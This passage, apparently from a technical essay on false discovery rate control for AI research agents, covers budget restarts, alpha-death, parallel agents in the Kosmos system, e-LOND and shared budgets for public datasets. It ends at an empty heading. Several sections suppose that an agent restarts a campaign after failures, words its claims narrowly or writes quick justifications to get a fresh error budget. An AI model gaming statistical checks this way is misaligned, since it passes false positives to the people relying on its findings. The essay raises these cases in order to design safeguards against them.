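Sargsyan describes FDR control as a property of "a whole campaign of tests", and the Lean theorem covers any campaign whose length doesn't depend on its results. The program creates its error budget from a configuration at the start of each campaign, so a second launch creates a new budget. The check on the test counter still passes, because the counter also goes up by one with each test in the second campaign.

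The figures in the rest of this discussion of restarts are calculated from the published formula. Sargsyan doesn't report them. With a target of 0.05 and a starting budget of 0.005, the first threshold is about 0.00027. After 99 tests without a discovery, the next threshold is about 0.000002. Restarting at that point raises the threshold about 129-fold, so a p-value of 0.0001, which would have failed in the old campaign, would count as a discovery in the new one. The proofs that rule out overspending the budget, even in the seventeenth decimal place, don't cover restarts.

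The restart also doubles the chance of detecting a real effect, but it makes a false positive 129 times as likely. In Sargsyan's simulation, the p-value of a real effect falls below x with probability x^0.15, so a real effect would have a 14% chance of passing the 100th threshold and a 29% chance of passing the first threshold of a new campaign.

Restarting a campaign is also attractive only after failure. The test that follows a discovery has a threshold of at least 0.0024, about nine times the first threshold of a new campaign, so an operator who wants more discoveries would continue the successful campaigns and restart the others. Restarting the list of thresholds can be valid. The first version of LORD, from *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015), does this after every discovery, because each discovery increases the error budget enough to allow it.

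The table shows what happens to 1,000 independent tests with no real effects, depending on how often the operator restarts. The spending figures assume that no campaign makes a discovery.

| How the tests are divided | Thresholds spent per campaign | Total spent | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 campaign of 1,000 tests | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.15% |
| 10 campaigns of 100 tests | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 1.0% |
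| 100 campaigns of 10 tests | 0.0006 | 0.057 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 campaigns of 1 test | 0.00027 | 0.27 | 23% |

Since every discovery here is false, the last column is also the FDR over all 1,000 tests. Each one-test campaign has a false positive rate of only 0.027%. An unbroken campaign of 10,000 tests would use only about 0.0019 from the error budget.

The table also shows that a few restarts do little harm with these settings. If there are no real effects, a campaign's chance of making any discovery is at most its starting budget of 0.005. Ten campaigns of any length therefore have at most a 5% chance of making any discovery between them. With the starting budget of 0.025 that Sargsyan uses in the case studies, only two campaigns are guaranteed to stay within 5%. All of this assumes that each campaign tests new data.

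### Alpha-death and decaying memory

Ramdas and colleagues call running out of budget "alpha-death". LORD's thresholds never reach zero, but after a long run of failures only an extremely strong effect can pass them. In one of the simulations by Ramdas and colleagues, where 1% of the hypotheses were real effects, the budget ran out and the search made no more discoveries. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) calls alpha-death the biggest practical problem with controlling the FDR in that field. An agent at this point can keep testing with almost no chance of success, stop, or start again. Starting again is the easiest way to get results, and it may happen anyway when the context window fills up.

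Better settings can't fully solve the problem. In *A Regret Perspective on Online Multiple Testing*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that when the first half of the hypotheses in a search are false leads and the second half are real but weak effects, the number of real effects missed by LORD and similar methods grows in proportion to the length of the search. The thresholds that guard against false positives in the first half have become too small to detect the weak effects by the time the second half begins.

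Their remedy adds a random amount, up to κα/√t, to the threshold for test t, where κ is a number the user chooses. They prove a limit on the resulting increase in the FDR and show that the increase disappears in the long run if the mix of real and null hypotheses is stable. It can still be large at first. With κ at 1 and a target of 0.05, the formula implies about 1.5 additional false positives, on average, in 1,000 tests of true null hypotheses. Restarting LORD before each of those tests would produce about 0.27. A smaller κ would reduce the number but also detect fewer real effects.

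Another approach, used in *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (2025), is to keep collecting data on each hypothesis before making a final decision about it. This suits a retailer whose products keep getting new reviews, but an agent with one fixed file has no more data to collect.

Ramdas and colleagues change the guarantee itself. Their decaying-memory FDR gives each discovery a weight that shrinks with age:

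mem-FDR = E[weighted number of false discoveries / max(weighted number of all discoveries, 1)]

A discovery made k steps ago has weight δ^k, where the user chooses δ. If δ is 0.99, a discovery from 100 steps ago counts about 37% as much as a new one, and one from 500 steps ago counts less than 1% as much.

This allows a restart under fixed rules. When the budget runs low, the analyst stops testing and waits while the weights of past discoveries shrink. Once the total weight falls below a chosen tolerance, the procedure begins again with a full budget. In a simulation by Ramdas and colleagues, with δ at 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, the weight of a single new discovery would take 230 steps to fall that far. The search that waited went on to make new discoveries, while the one that didn't wait made none. They also suggest resetting the budget on fixed dates, such as the start of each financial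 quarter.

Both versions are stricter than an agent's restart, because the analyst chooses the rule beforehand and can't reset whenever the results disappoint. But their guarantee is weaker than ordinary FDR control. It mainly limits the share of false discoveries among recent ones, so the share among everything the search has found could exceed the target.

Decaying memory makes sense for a company that runs new experiments every week, because its old results lose relevance. It makes much less sense for an agent that keeps searching one file, because the file hasn't changed after 230 steps of waiting. Ramdas and colleagues themselves say that alpha-death is "perfectly reasonable" for a single batch of p-values. The analyst has used up the budget for that batch and made all the discoveries it allows.

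These methods also depend on assumptions about how the tests relate to one another. The proof for decaying memory assumes independent p-values. *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) says practical applications usually violate this assumption, and it proposes decaying-memory methods that allow more kinds of dependence. Even with these methods, the evidence from each test must be valid given all the earlier decisions, and an agent can easily break that requirement by returning to data it has already searched.

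### Saving the budget with the dataset

Preventing restarts from resetting the error budget would take very little storage. LORD calculates the next threshold from the target, the starting budget, the weights, the number of tests so far and the positions of the discoveries. If the program saved these values in a record attached to the dataset, and every launch had to load that record, an agent that restarted after 99 failures would continue at a threshold of 0.000002. Each test would then count against the dataset's budget, whether a new session, a subagent or a retry ran it.

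Sessions that run at the same time would need further rules, because two of them could load the same record and use the same threshold. Sargsyan leaves asynchronous testing as an extension. Many research groups using the same dataset would need to share one record.

Saving the budget doesn't solve the problem of reused validation rows. The independence condition holds within one campaign because each hypothesis is tested on rows that played no part in earlier decisions. If a second campaign divides up the same rows, its hypotheses may come from what the first campaign found in them.

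The note about region 14 caused the same problem, and LORD's strict first threshold doesn't prevent it. If a first campaign gives a new campaign the best of 2,000 useless, independently tested ideas, that idea has about a 41% chance of passing the new campaign's first threshold when tested on the same rows. On new rows, the chance would be 0.027%.

A saved budget would prevent this particular false positive, because the idea already failed at a more lenient threshold and the thresholds only get stricter until there is a discovery. But the agent could instead combine ten changes that each looked slightly helpful on the old rows. The combination is a new hypothesis, and its p-value on those rows would tend to be too small because the agent chose the changes for their results there. Javanmard and Montanari offer a stricter version of LORD for dependent p-values, but it still requires each p-value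 to be valid by itself, and this one wouldn't be.

The record would therefore also have to list the rows that earlier tests used, and the harness would have to block their reuse. This would use up a dataset quickly. In the simulated dataset where Sargsyan's system found all three real improvements, five tests used about 720 rows each, or about 3,600 of the 6,000 rows, so a second campaign of the same size would need new data.

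## Parallel agents on one dataset: the Kosmos system and methods for simultaneous tests

Storing an error budget with a dataset is simple if only one test runs at a time. Kosmos, an AI scientist that Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, runs up to ten agents at once on the same data. Its agents share a memory of their findings, but the paper describing Kosmos doesn't report how many statistical tests they ran. Parallel agents can also exceed an error budget if they see the same remaining amount and each use it, and their results depend on one another because they share data. Statisticians have methods for both problems, but these methods somewhat reduce statistical power.

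### How Kosmos works

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a cycle with three steps:

1. Kosmos starts up to ten tasks in parallel. A separate agent carries out each task, either by analysing the data or by searching the scientific literature.
2. Kosmos adds summaries of the agents' outputs to a shared memory, which its developers call a world model.
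3. Kosmos uses the world model to propose tasks for the next cycle.

At the end, Kosmos writes reports on its main discoveries. Every statement in a report cites either a publication or a notebook, which is a file containing an agent's code and results.

An average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks. The agents execute about 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. No single agent could fit all of this in its context window, so later agents rely on the summaries.

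### How accurate its statements were

Expert scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. The paper gives the total and the percentages, and the other counts in the table were calculated from these.

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
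| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Interpretations did worst, which Mitchener and colleagues say is probably because Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. There were only 19 interpretations, so the true share could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%.

The 85.5% doesn't show how many findings were false positives. The evaluators checked data-analysis statements by trying to reproduce them with their own analysis of the same dataset. This can catch mistakes, and one evaluator found that an agent had apparently mixed up the values for some mice. But a chance pattern is still in the data when a second person analyses it. In the earlier pricing example, any competent analyst would have reproduced the small p-value for region 14.

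The research groups that worked with Kosmos also reported that the number of valuable findings grew as the number of cycles rose to 20. But running more tests also produces more false positives, so the increase alone can't show that the findings are real.

### How summaries lose the count

Mitchener and colleagues report the number of tasks, papers and lines of code in a run, but not the number of statistical tests. They mention corrections for multiple tests only within single analyses. In a search for proteins that affect heart scarring, for example, Kosmos used a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0000352, which implies about 1,420 tests. The leading protein, SOD2, had a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹³. This result would stay significant even after a correction for a billion tests, so the unreported total hardly matters here.

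The total matters much more for weaker results. In a diabetes study, Kosmos searched several databases for proteins that might regulate a set of five genes. It considered 12 candidates and found one significant match, for the protein ATF3 (p = 0.042). Another match for ATF3 was not significant (p = 0.31). The paper doesn't say whether the 0.042 is already corrected. If it isn't, correcting for these two results alone would raise it to 0.084. Separate genetic data support a role in diabetes for one of the five genes, but they don't test the link to ATF3.

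Suppose each of the 166 data-analysis tasks involves ten independent tests and there are no real effects. Each agent corrects for its own ten tests by using a threshold of 0.005, so about eight of the 1,660 tests would still be significant by chance. If the agents' summaries contained only positive findings, the world model would hold about eight false discoveries that all seemed properly corrected. If every agent also reported its failures in general terms, Kosmos could count the tasks but not the tests. The Bonferroni threshold for the whole run depends on the number of tests and would be about 0.00003 (0.05 divided by 1,660).

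The paper doesn't specify whether the summaries in the world model include unsuccessful tests. The final reports leave out much of the search. An average report contains three or four discovery narratives, each based on eight or nine agents' work, so a report with four narratives draws on at most 36 of about 200 tasks. A reader can open the notebook behind each statement, but would need the other notebooks too to count the tests.

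Edison Scientific may well be able to count the tests. For a study of Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles and produced reports after cycles 8 and 35. The team preferred the earlier discoveries, wrote new summaries of them, and generated a final report from these summaries and the agents' records from all 35 cycles, so the records still existed at that point. Choosing between the two reports was a further selection step. Preliminary runs for three of the paper's seven discoveries also gave different results depending on how the researchers had prepared the data. The paper doesn't show those runs, so even a complete count for the published runs would be too low.

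The shared memory may soon extend well beyond one run. Fierce Biotech's *Incyte inks deal with Edison Scientific to train AI through drug discovery* describes a partnership in which Kosmos will learn from the drug company Incyte's data. Edison Scientific has also announced an agreement with Pfizer under which lessons from each drug programme will inform the others. Not knowing how many tests led to a lesson does little harm if a second programme tests it on its own new data. But when both programmes use the same data, agents in the second may mistake a result selected in the first for a new hypothesis.

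In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) proposes that AI systems keep a record linking each experimental result to the hypothesis behind it. Such a record could serve as a ledger if it included failures and named the dataset used in each test. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) describe a different safeguard, used in one case study of a newer system, OpenScientist. They report that the system's model for predicting survival from blood proteins worked in a group of patients whose data they had hidden from it. A single check of this kind, like Shin's holdout, doesn't require counting the earlier attempts.

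### Ten agents spending the same budget

Even a ledger attached to the dataset can fail when agents work at the same time. Suppose the ledger has an error budget of 0.05 and ten agents start together. Each agent reads the balance, finds 0.05 available and runs one test at that threshold. Each agent's log shows a single test within the budget, but together the tests use 0.5, ten times the budget. If the tests are independent and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

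The same thing can happen at a bank if two cash machines read an account balance before either records a withdrawal. To prevent it, the ledger has to reserve each agent's share of the budget before the agent starts. It gives the first agent 0.005 and reduces the balance to 0.045 in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. After ten reservations the balance is zero, so an eleventh agent can't run a test. By the union bound, the chance of any false positive is then at most 5%. If an agent crashes, its share can return to the budget only if the cause of the crash was unrelated to the result.

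### Thresholds for tests that overlap in time

Equal shares of the budget work well when the operator knows how many agents will run, but less well for a long search in which tests start at different times and discoveries add to the budget. Methods such as LORD set each threshold using the results of earlier tests, and some of those results don't exist yet if the tests overlap.

Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2018), in *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses*, show that a program can't ignore unfinished tests when it sets thresholds. If it does, and a hundred tests start before any finishes, they all get the same threshold, which is the double-spending problem again. In a simulation with a target FDR of 5%, a version of LORD that ignored unfinished tests met the target only when at least 40% of the tested effects were real.

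Their solution gives each new test a conflict set, which lists the earlier tests whose results must not influence its threshold. These include tests that are still running and recent tests that may share data with the new one. The program counts the thresholds of all these tests as spent, but assumes that none of them will produce a discovery. It then chooses the new threshold so that:

(sum of all thresholds so far, including the new one) / max(discoveries outside the conflict set, 1) ≤ α

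For example, suppose α is 0.05 and every test uses separate data. The finished tests have produced four discoveries, and their thresholds add up to 0.15. Four discoveries allow a total of 4 × 0.05 = 0.20, so 0.05 remains. Ten agents that start together can each use a threshold of 0.005. If three of them make discoveries, the allowed total rises to 0.35 once they finish, and later agents can use higher thresholds.

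This caution makes real effects harder to detect. The more tests run in parallel, the longer it takes for discoveries to add to the budget. With an unlimited number of parallel tests, the method becomes alpha spending.

A simpler method works for agents that analyse a fixed file. Such an agent doesn't need a threshold until it has a p-value, so the program can queue finished tests and assign each one the next threshold. Zrnic and colleagues accept this approach when every test can wait for its threshold. Many tests that collect data over time can't wait, because the threshold determines when they stop. A queue also doesn't solve the problem of tests that share data.

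The main proof by Zrnic and colleagues shows control of the modified false discovery rate (mFDR), a version of the ratio that Foster and Stine used. The mFDR is E[V] / E[max(R, 1)], where V is the number of false discoveries and R is the total number of discoveries. They write that researchers can pool discoveries from separate searches and still control the mFDR, as long as each search controls it, but this can't be true in general. In the double-spending example, each agent has an mFDR of 5%. Pooling all ten gives an expected 0.5 false discoveries and an expected denominator of about 1.1, so the pooled mFDR is about 46%. The rate rises because each separate mFDR counts at least one discovery in its denominator, even if the search found nothing, while the pooled mFDR applies that minimum only once. Pooling keeps the mFDR controlled only when the searches make enough real discoveries, so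 it doesn't justify giving every agent its own budget.

The proofs also assume that a test's finishing time is unrelated to its result. An agent that stops as soon as it finds something significant would violate this assumption.

### Why shared data is harder to handle

Tests on the same dataset are usually dependent because they use the same sample. If a sample of customers happens to include unusually many big spenders, every analysis of spending will reflect this, whichever agent runs it, so several tests can give false positives together. The Bonferroni correction still works when tests are dependent, but LORD's proof assumes independent p-values.

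One approach is to divide the tests into batches. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), a review of the field, describes batch methods that detect more real effects than methods that handle tests one at a time. A Kosmos cycle of up to ten tasks looks like a natural batch, but these methods assume that the tests are independent or depend on each other only in limited ways.

Zrnic and colleagues' batch method allows any kind of dependence within a batch, but each new batch must use fresh data. Kosmos returns to the same dataset in every cycle, so its whole run would count as one batch. The thresholds for the run would then add up to at most 0.05, however many discoveries it made. For 1,660 tests, the average threshold would be about 0.00003, the same as with Bonferroni.

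### E-values and e-LOND

*Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) introduces e-LOND, which lets discoveries relax the thresholds for later tests even when all the tests share data. It uses e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Larger e-values are stronger evidence against the null.

An e-value works like the money left after betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds, starting with one dollar. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair. A gambler who expects heads makes bets that multiply the money by 1.5 after heads and by 0.5 after tails. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1, so the bets gain nothing on average. Eight heads in a row would turn one dollar into 1.5^8 ≈ 25.6 dollars, for an e-value of about 25.6.

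If the null hypothesis is true, an e-value averages at most 1, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value is at least 20 therefore has the same maximum false positive rate as a p-value threshold of 0.05.

The threshold that e-LOND sets for test number t is:

α_t = α · γ_t · (D + 1)

Here D is the number of earlier discoveries, and the γ values are weights that add up to at most 1. The test counts as a discovery if its e-value is at least 1/α_t. With ten planned tests, equal weights of 0.1 and an α of 0.05, the first test needs an e-value of 200. The required e-value falls to 100 after one discovery and to 20 after nine.

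The method controls the FDR at α under any dependence between the e-values, and the argument is short:

1. If test t is a false discovery, it makes up at most 1/(D + 1) of all discoveries, because D others came before it.
2. To pass the threshold, its e-value times α_t must be at least 1. Its share of the discoveries is therefore at most its e-value times α_t/(D + 1), which equals its e-value times α · γ_t.
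3. The expected e-value under a true null hypothesis is at most 1, so the expected share is at most α · γ_t.
4. The weights add up to at most 1, so all the false discoveries together have an expected share of at most α.

None of these steps requires the tests to be independent. The argument also suggests how to use e-LOND with parallel agents, although Xu and Ramdas don't discuss this. An agent that reads an outdated value of D gets a stricter threshold than necessary, which is safe. But two agents must not use the same weight, so the ledger still has to reserve a weight for each test.

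### What e-LOND costs in power

An e-value often indicates weaker evidence than a p-value from the same data. The chance of eight heads in a row from a fair coin is 1/256, so the p-value is about 0.004. The e-value of 25.6 corresponds to a threshold of 1/25.6, or about 0.039. Betting everything on heads would have given an e-value of 256, but a single tail would have reduced it to zero, and the gambler has to choose the bet before seeing the flips.

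Most analysis software produces p-values, and converting them to e-values loses a lot of statistical power. One valid conversion, 1/(2√p), turns a p-value of 0.0001 into an e-value of 50. e-LOND requires an e-value of 200 for the first of ten tests, which would take a p-value of about 0.000006 with this conversion, compared with 0.005 under Bonferroni.

Xu and Ramdas therefore recommend an older method, r-LOND, when only p-values are available. It also allows any dependence among the p-values, but divides the threshold for test t by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which is about 2.9 for the tenth test and 8 for the 1,660th. In a search of ten equally weighted tests, the tenth test's threshold would be as lenient as Bonferroni's only after two earlier discoveries. If an operator knows the number of tests and expects few discoveries, Bonferroni is probably better.

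In simulations with 1,000 hypotheses, e-LOND detected more real effects than r-LOND throughout. The conflict-set version of LORD detected more than e-LOND when each test depended on only a few others. It had to ignore more discoveries as the dependence spread, and e-LOND detected more once each test depended on others up to about 150 to 250 places away. The simulated tests were of a kind for which good p-values come from e-values, so the results may not apply to an agent running ordinary regressions.

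On real data about potential HIV drugs, e-LOND detected the fewest real effects of the four methods compared, and most of the e-values fell just short of their thresholds. A randomised version of e-LOND, which multiplies the required e-value by a random number between 0 and 1, detected the most. It keeps the same FDR guarantee, but an agent could break that guarantee by restarting the test and drawing another random number, so the ledger would have to store the first draw.

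### Follow-up tests on the same data

e-LOND allows any dependence between tests, but each e-value must be valid on its own. That is reasonable to assume for the first cycle of a Kosmos run if Kosmos chooses the hypotheses before any agent looks at the data. In the second cycle, however, it chooses hypotheses based on what the first cycle found in the same data.

In the pricing example, an agent tested 20 regions and a later session followed up the best one. The largest of 20 e-values can have an expected value as high as 20 even if no region has a real effect, so it is no longer a valid e-value. Dividing it by 20 makes it valid again, because the largest can't exceed the sum of all 20. But this correction again requires the later session to have a record of the number of tests.

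Running more agents on the same data doesn't solve the problem either. For two of the discoveries, Mitchener and colleagues gave five new agents the original dataset and asked them to test Kosmos's claim. All five agents supported the claim both times, but they would probably also have supported a chance pattern in that dataset.

The researchers' tests on other datasets are much stronger evidence. One discovery was that ageing neurons in a vulnerable part of the mouse brain lose proteins that help maintain their outer membrane. All five agents found support for this in another group's mouse data, and four found a similar change in data from people with Alzheimer's disease. The other discovery was that a group of proteins around neurons starts to decline faster at a particular stage of Alzheimer's disease, with an original p-value of 0.017. The researchers confirmed the decline in a second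 dataset but didn't test its timing there.

Lindon recommends e-values and FDR control for agents that run experiments on software updates. Those agents can try each new version on a fresh random sample of devices, so a hypothesis inspired by one experiment is tested on new data in the next. Kosmos can't fetch outside data by itself, and many of its datasets are too small to divide between cycles. For example, the Alzheimer's run had 35 cycles, and its samples came from ten patients.

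## One error budget for everyone who uses a public dataset

The agents in a Kosmos run belong to one operator, who could make them share an error budget. The users of a public dataset often don't know about one another, so each corrects only for their own tests. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, argue that tests by different people can still belong to one family. Under a proposal called the Quality Preserving Database, a manager would control the shared budget, and users would contribute new data in exchange for running tests. Other researchers disagree that tests of separate claims should share a budget.

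### When tests by different people form one family

Thompson and colleagues start with a dataset of three variables. A researcher tests whether the first variable is related to the second (p = 0.001) and to the third (p = 0.04). With a Bonferroni correction for two tests, the threshold is 0.025, so only the first result is significant. If the researcher instead runs only the first test and publishes the dataset, and someone else runs the second, each has run one test and uses a threshold of 0.05. Both results are then significant, although the data and the tests are the same.

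The two situations differ only in who ran the tests and when. Thompson and colleagues argue that neither difference can create a new family of tests. If either could, researchers could correct for multiple tests just by waiting before they ran the next one or by giving each test to a different colleague. Their rule of thumb is that tests form one family if they would have formed one had they been run together. The same reasoning applies to an agent that starts a new session or gives each test to a subagent.

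Under this rule, only some reuses of a dataset need a correction. Tests belong to the same family if they are exploratory or help to answer the same or related questions. A later researcher who asks a "conceptually distinct question" can start a new family with a full budget, but has to justify doing so. An agent can write a plausible justification in seconds, so someone else would have to approve it before the agent runs the test.

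### Three ways to share a budget

Thompson and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets, ran 100 tests between unrelated variables on each, and compared three corrections. With alpha spending and alpha investing, each test used half of the remaining error budget. The third method, which they call alpha debt, gives test number i a threshold of 0.05/i. Each researcher corrects for all the tests so far, but nobody revises the earlier results.

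The probabilities in the table, except the one for alpha investing, are calculated from the thresholds for 100 independent tests with no real effects. The last three columns show whether each method preserves the incentive to share data, open access to the data and a stable error rate.

| Method | Thresholds for tests 1, 2 and 20 | Chance of any false positive in 100 tests | Sharing incentive | Open access | Stable error rate |
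|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction across users | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 99% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alpha spending | 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00000005 | 5% | No | No | Yes |
| Alpha investing | Close to alpha spending until the first discovery | Under 5% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alpha debt | 0.05, 0.025, 0.0025 | 23% | Yes | Yes | No |

Alpha spending makes the team that collected the data use a stricter threshold for its own first test, which discourages it from sharing. It also gives everyone a reason to keep others from using the data, because each outside test uses up part of the budget. Alpha investing needs a dated record of every test and its result, because if researchers report only their discoveries, the budget keeps growing and the thresholds become too lenient. Thompson and colleagues consider alpha investing compatible with sharing, but this is debatable because their settings would also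 give the first team a threshold of about 0.025.

With alpha debt, the first team keeps its threshold of 0.05, and later users need to know only how many tests came before theirs. Even if they undercount, their threshold is stricter than it would be with no correction. But the chance of at least one false positive keeps growing, from about 14% after 10 tests to 23% after 100 and 31% after 1,000.

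All three methods also detect real effects better when researchers test them early. If the real effects come late, alpha debt does about as well as a Bonferroni correction for all 100 tests, while alpha spending has almost no budget left. One of the paper's reviewers objected that this penalizes good ideas that come late, and suggested saving part of the budget for them. Thompson and colleagues agree that a field could spend its budget more slowly, for example by having the first ten tests share 5% of it, but they point out that the plan fails if a single researcher ignores it.

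### A test on brain scans

To see how much the choice matters, Thompson and colleagues used data from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. They tested 68 measurements of cortical thickness against 182 measures of behaviour, for a total of 12,376 tests. They treated each measure of behaviour as a study by a different research group, which corrected for its own 68 tests by controlling the false discovery rate. They then used the methods in the table to correct across groups. In the last column, the groups with the strongest results tended to go first.

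| Correction across the 182 studies | Average findings, random order | Average findings, strongest results early |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 44 |
| Alpha debt | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Alpha investing | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Alpha spending | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| One correction for all 12,376 tests | 2 | 2 |

Without a correction across groups, 30 of the 182 studies would have reported at least one finding, compared with two under the joint correction. If each group had used the stricter Bonferroni correction for its own tests, 29 would still have reported at least one.

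Thompson and colleagues suggest that the extra findings are false positives if the joint correction is a good standard, but that is probably too strong. If cortical thickness had nothing to do with any of these behaviours, Bonferroni corrections within each study would leave at most about nine of the 182 studies with a false positive on average, but 29 had a finding. The behavioural measures overlap, so false positives could come in clusters, but some of the 29 studies may also have found real effects that a correction for 12,376 tests was too strict to detect. A reviewer suggested scrambling the data to remove any real effects, which would have helped to distinguish between these two explanations.

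### The case against a shared family

Many researchers object to making one test stricter because of an unrelated one. *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (Rothman, 1990), a well-known statement of this view, argued that corrections make sense only if chance is the default explanation for everything in the data. Rothman called this assumption the universal null hypothesis and said it contradicts the basic premises of empirical research. Corrections also cause scientists to miss real effects. Rothman pointed out that at a threshold of 0.05, a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of rejection "whether one or one billion are examined". The argument carried weight partly because Rothman was the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology* and wrote a widely used textbook, as *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) notes.

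*Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) makes the argument more precise by asking which tests could support a given claim. Suppose a researcher compares men's and women's attitudes towards biology, chemistry and physics, and gets p-values of 0.011, 0.979 and 0.150. A claim that attitudes differ towards at least one of the three sciences needs a correction for three tests, because any of them could have supported it, but a claim about biology alone needs no correction, because only the biology test could support it. Rubin holds that claims of this second kind need no correction even if the researcher makes millions of them from one dataset.

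This view gives the opposite answer in the three-variable example. The result with a p-value of 0.04 would be significant in both situations, and correcting for two tests in the first one would be a mistake. Such corrections are common. Rubin cites a review of 109 psychology articles that corrected for multiple tests, and all 109 then interpreted each test separately.

Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, extends the argument to hidden tests. A researcher runs 20 tests and reports only number 13, the only significant one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that the relevant error rate is the chance that the whole search finds something to report, which is up to 64% if there are no real effects. Rubin argues that the error rate is still 5%, because the researcher has made a claim only about hypothesis 13. Rubin accepts that hiding the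 other 19 results can bias broader conclusions, and leaves the false discovery rate out of the argument.

### The reply

Frane (2020) answers Rothman and an earlier paper by Rubin in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*. Frane argues that correcting for multiple tests doesn't assume that chance explains everything, because testing just two true null hypotheses raises the chance of at least one false positive (the family-wise error rate) from 5% to almost 10%. A Bonferroni correction also allows claims about individual hypotheses, since it limits the family-wise error rate no matter how many of the null hypotheses are true. Frane recommends larger samples to reduce the number of missed effects.

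Opponents of corrections often say that families of tests are arbitrary, since a family could include every test in a scientist's career. Frane replies that treating each test in isolation is just as extreme. Researchers must use judgement to choose a family, as they do to choose a sample size, but some choices are better than others.

Both 5% and 64% are correct. The 5% figure applies to a researcher who would report hypothesis 13 whatever the result, and the 64% figure applies to one who reports whichever hypothesis passes. A person who asks an agent to find something interesting usually needs the 64% figure.

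### What each view implies for an agent with many sessions

Suppose a company asks an agent whether a new price raises sales in any of its 200 shops, and the agent tests 20 shops in each of ten sessions. The right correction depends on what the agent reports.

- If the agent reports that the price works in at least one shop, all sides would correct for 200 tests, because any of them could have supported the claim. Rubin accepts in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) that the error rate for such a joint claim is too high without a correction.
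- If it reports only that the price works in shop 14, Mayo's approach would still take the search through 200 shops into account. Rubin's would not.
- If the company planned a separate decision for each shop and receives all 200 results, Rubin would test each one at 0.05. Thompson and colleagues could accept this if the company justified treating the shops as distinct questions. But about ten useless price changes would pass if none had any effect, so the company might prefer to control the false discovery rate.

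In the second case, an agent could avoid the correction by wording its claim narrowly. The company can prevent this by defining the family from its own question instead of the agent's answer. The company asked about any of the 200 shops, so the family includes all 200 tests. Session boundaries don't define the family under any of these views. Even on Rubin's view, ten sessions that pursue one joint claim need one correction.

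### Paying for tests with new data

A shared budget normally makes it harder for later users to detect real effects. Aharoni, Neuvirth and Rosset (2011), in *The quality preserving database*, propose to prevent this by charging for each test in new data. The extra data let later users detect the same effects at stricter thresholds. Rosset, in *Quality preserving and everlasting databases*, describes how the database would handle a request:

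1. The researcher tells the manager the null hypothesis and the type of test.
2. They agree on an effect size, the power to detect it and a price. Any two of these determine the third, so a researcher can pay less by accepting lower power.
3. The researcher provides the new samples or pays for the manager to collect them.
4. The manager runs the test and reports only whether the result is significant. The researcher never sees the p-value.

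Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, illustrate the price with two researchers. Researcher A wants to detect an increase of 1 unit in a measurement with a standard deviation of 10. The threshold is 0.05, and A wants a 90% chance of detecting the increase. For a one-sided test, the required number of samples is:

n = ((z₁ + z₂) × standard deviation / effect)²

Here z₁ is 1.645, the cutoff for a threshold of 0.05, and z₂ is 1.282, the value for 90% power. This gives 857 samples, the same number as in the database.

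But researcher B has already run a test on the same database at a threshold of 0.001. To keep the sum of the two thresholds at 0.05, the manager has to lower A's threshold to 0.049, which raises z₁ to about 1.655 and the required number of samples to 863. B therefore has to add six samples so that A's test keeps the same power.

### The general pricing rule

Six samples compensate for B's effect on one later test, but the database has to serve an unlimited number. Aharoni and Rosset therefore calculate the threshold for test number j as:

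α_j = W(j−1)(1 − q^c_j)

W(j−1) is the budget left after the previous test, c_j is the number of new samples the user contributes, and q is a constant between 0 and 1 that the manager sets in advance. The manager requires the smallest c_j that gives the requested power, counting the new samples as part of the database. After the test, the remaining budget is W(j−1) × q^c_j. The budget never reaches zero, and the thresholds never add up to more than the starting budget, so a starting budget of 0.05 keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%.

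The prices have to meet two conditions, fairness and stability. Fairness means that an easier test never costs more than a harder one at any given time. Stability means that each test's price has a fixed upper limit, however many tests other people run first.

The rule can keep the number of new samples required per test stable because new data help a test more than they reduce the budget. With q at 0.999, each new sample removes 0.1% of the remaining budget. In the example, six samples allowed researcher A's test to use a threshold 2% lower, or about 0.3% per sample. If several users in turn requested A's test from a database that started with 857 samples and a full budget, the first three would have to add 344, 210 and 145 new samples, whereas each would otherwise have to collect 857.

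Stability isn't guaranteed for very small effects, which need much larger samples. For this kind of test and a q of 0.999, the number of samples a user must add has an upper limit only for effects above about 0.045 standard deviations. A q closer to 1 would cover smaller effects, but each added sample would then provide a smaller share of the error budget.

### Why splitting requests doesn't help

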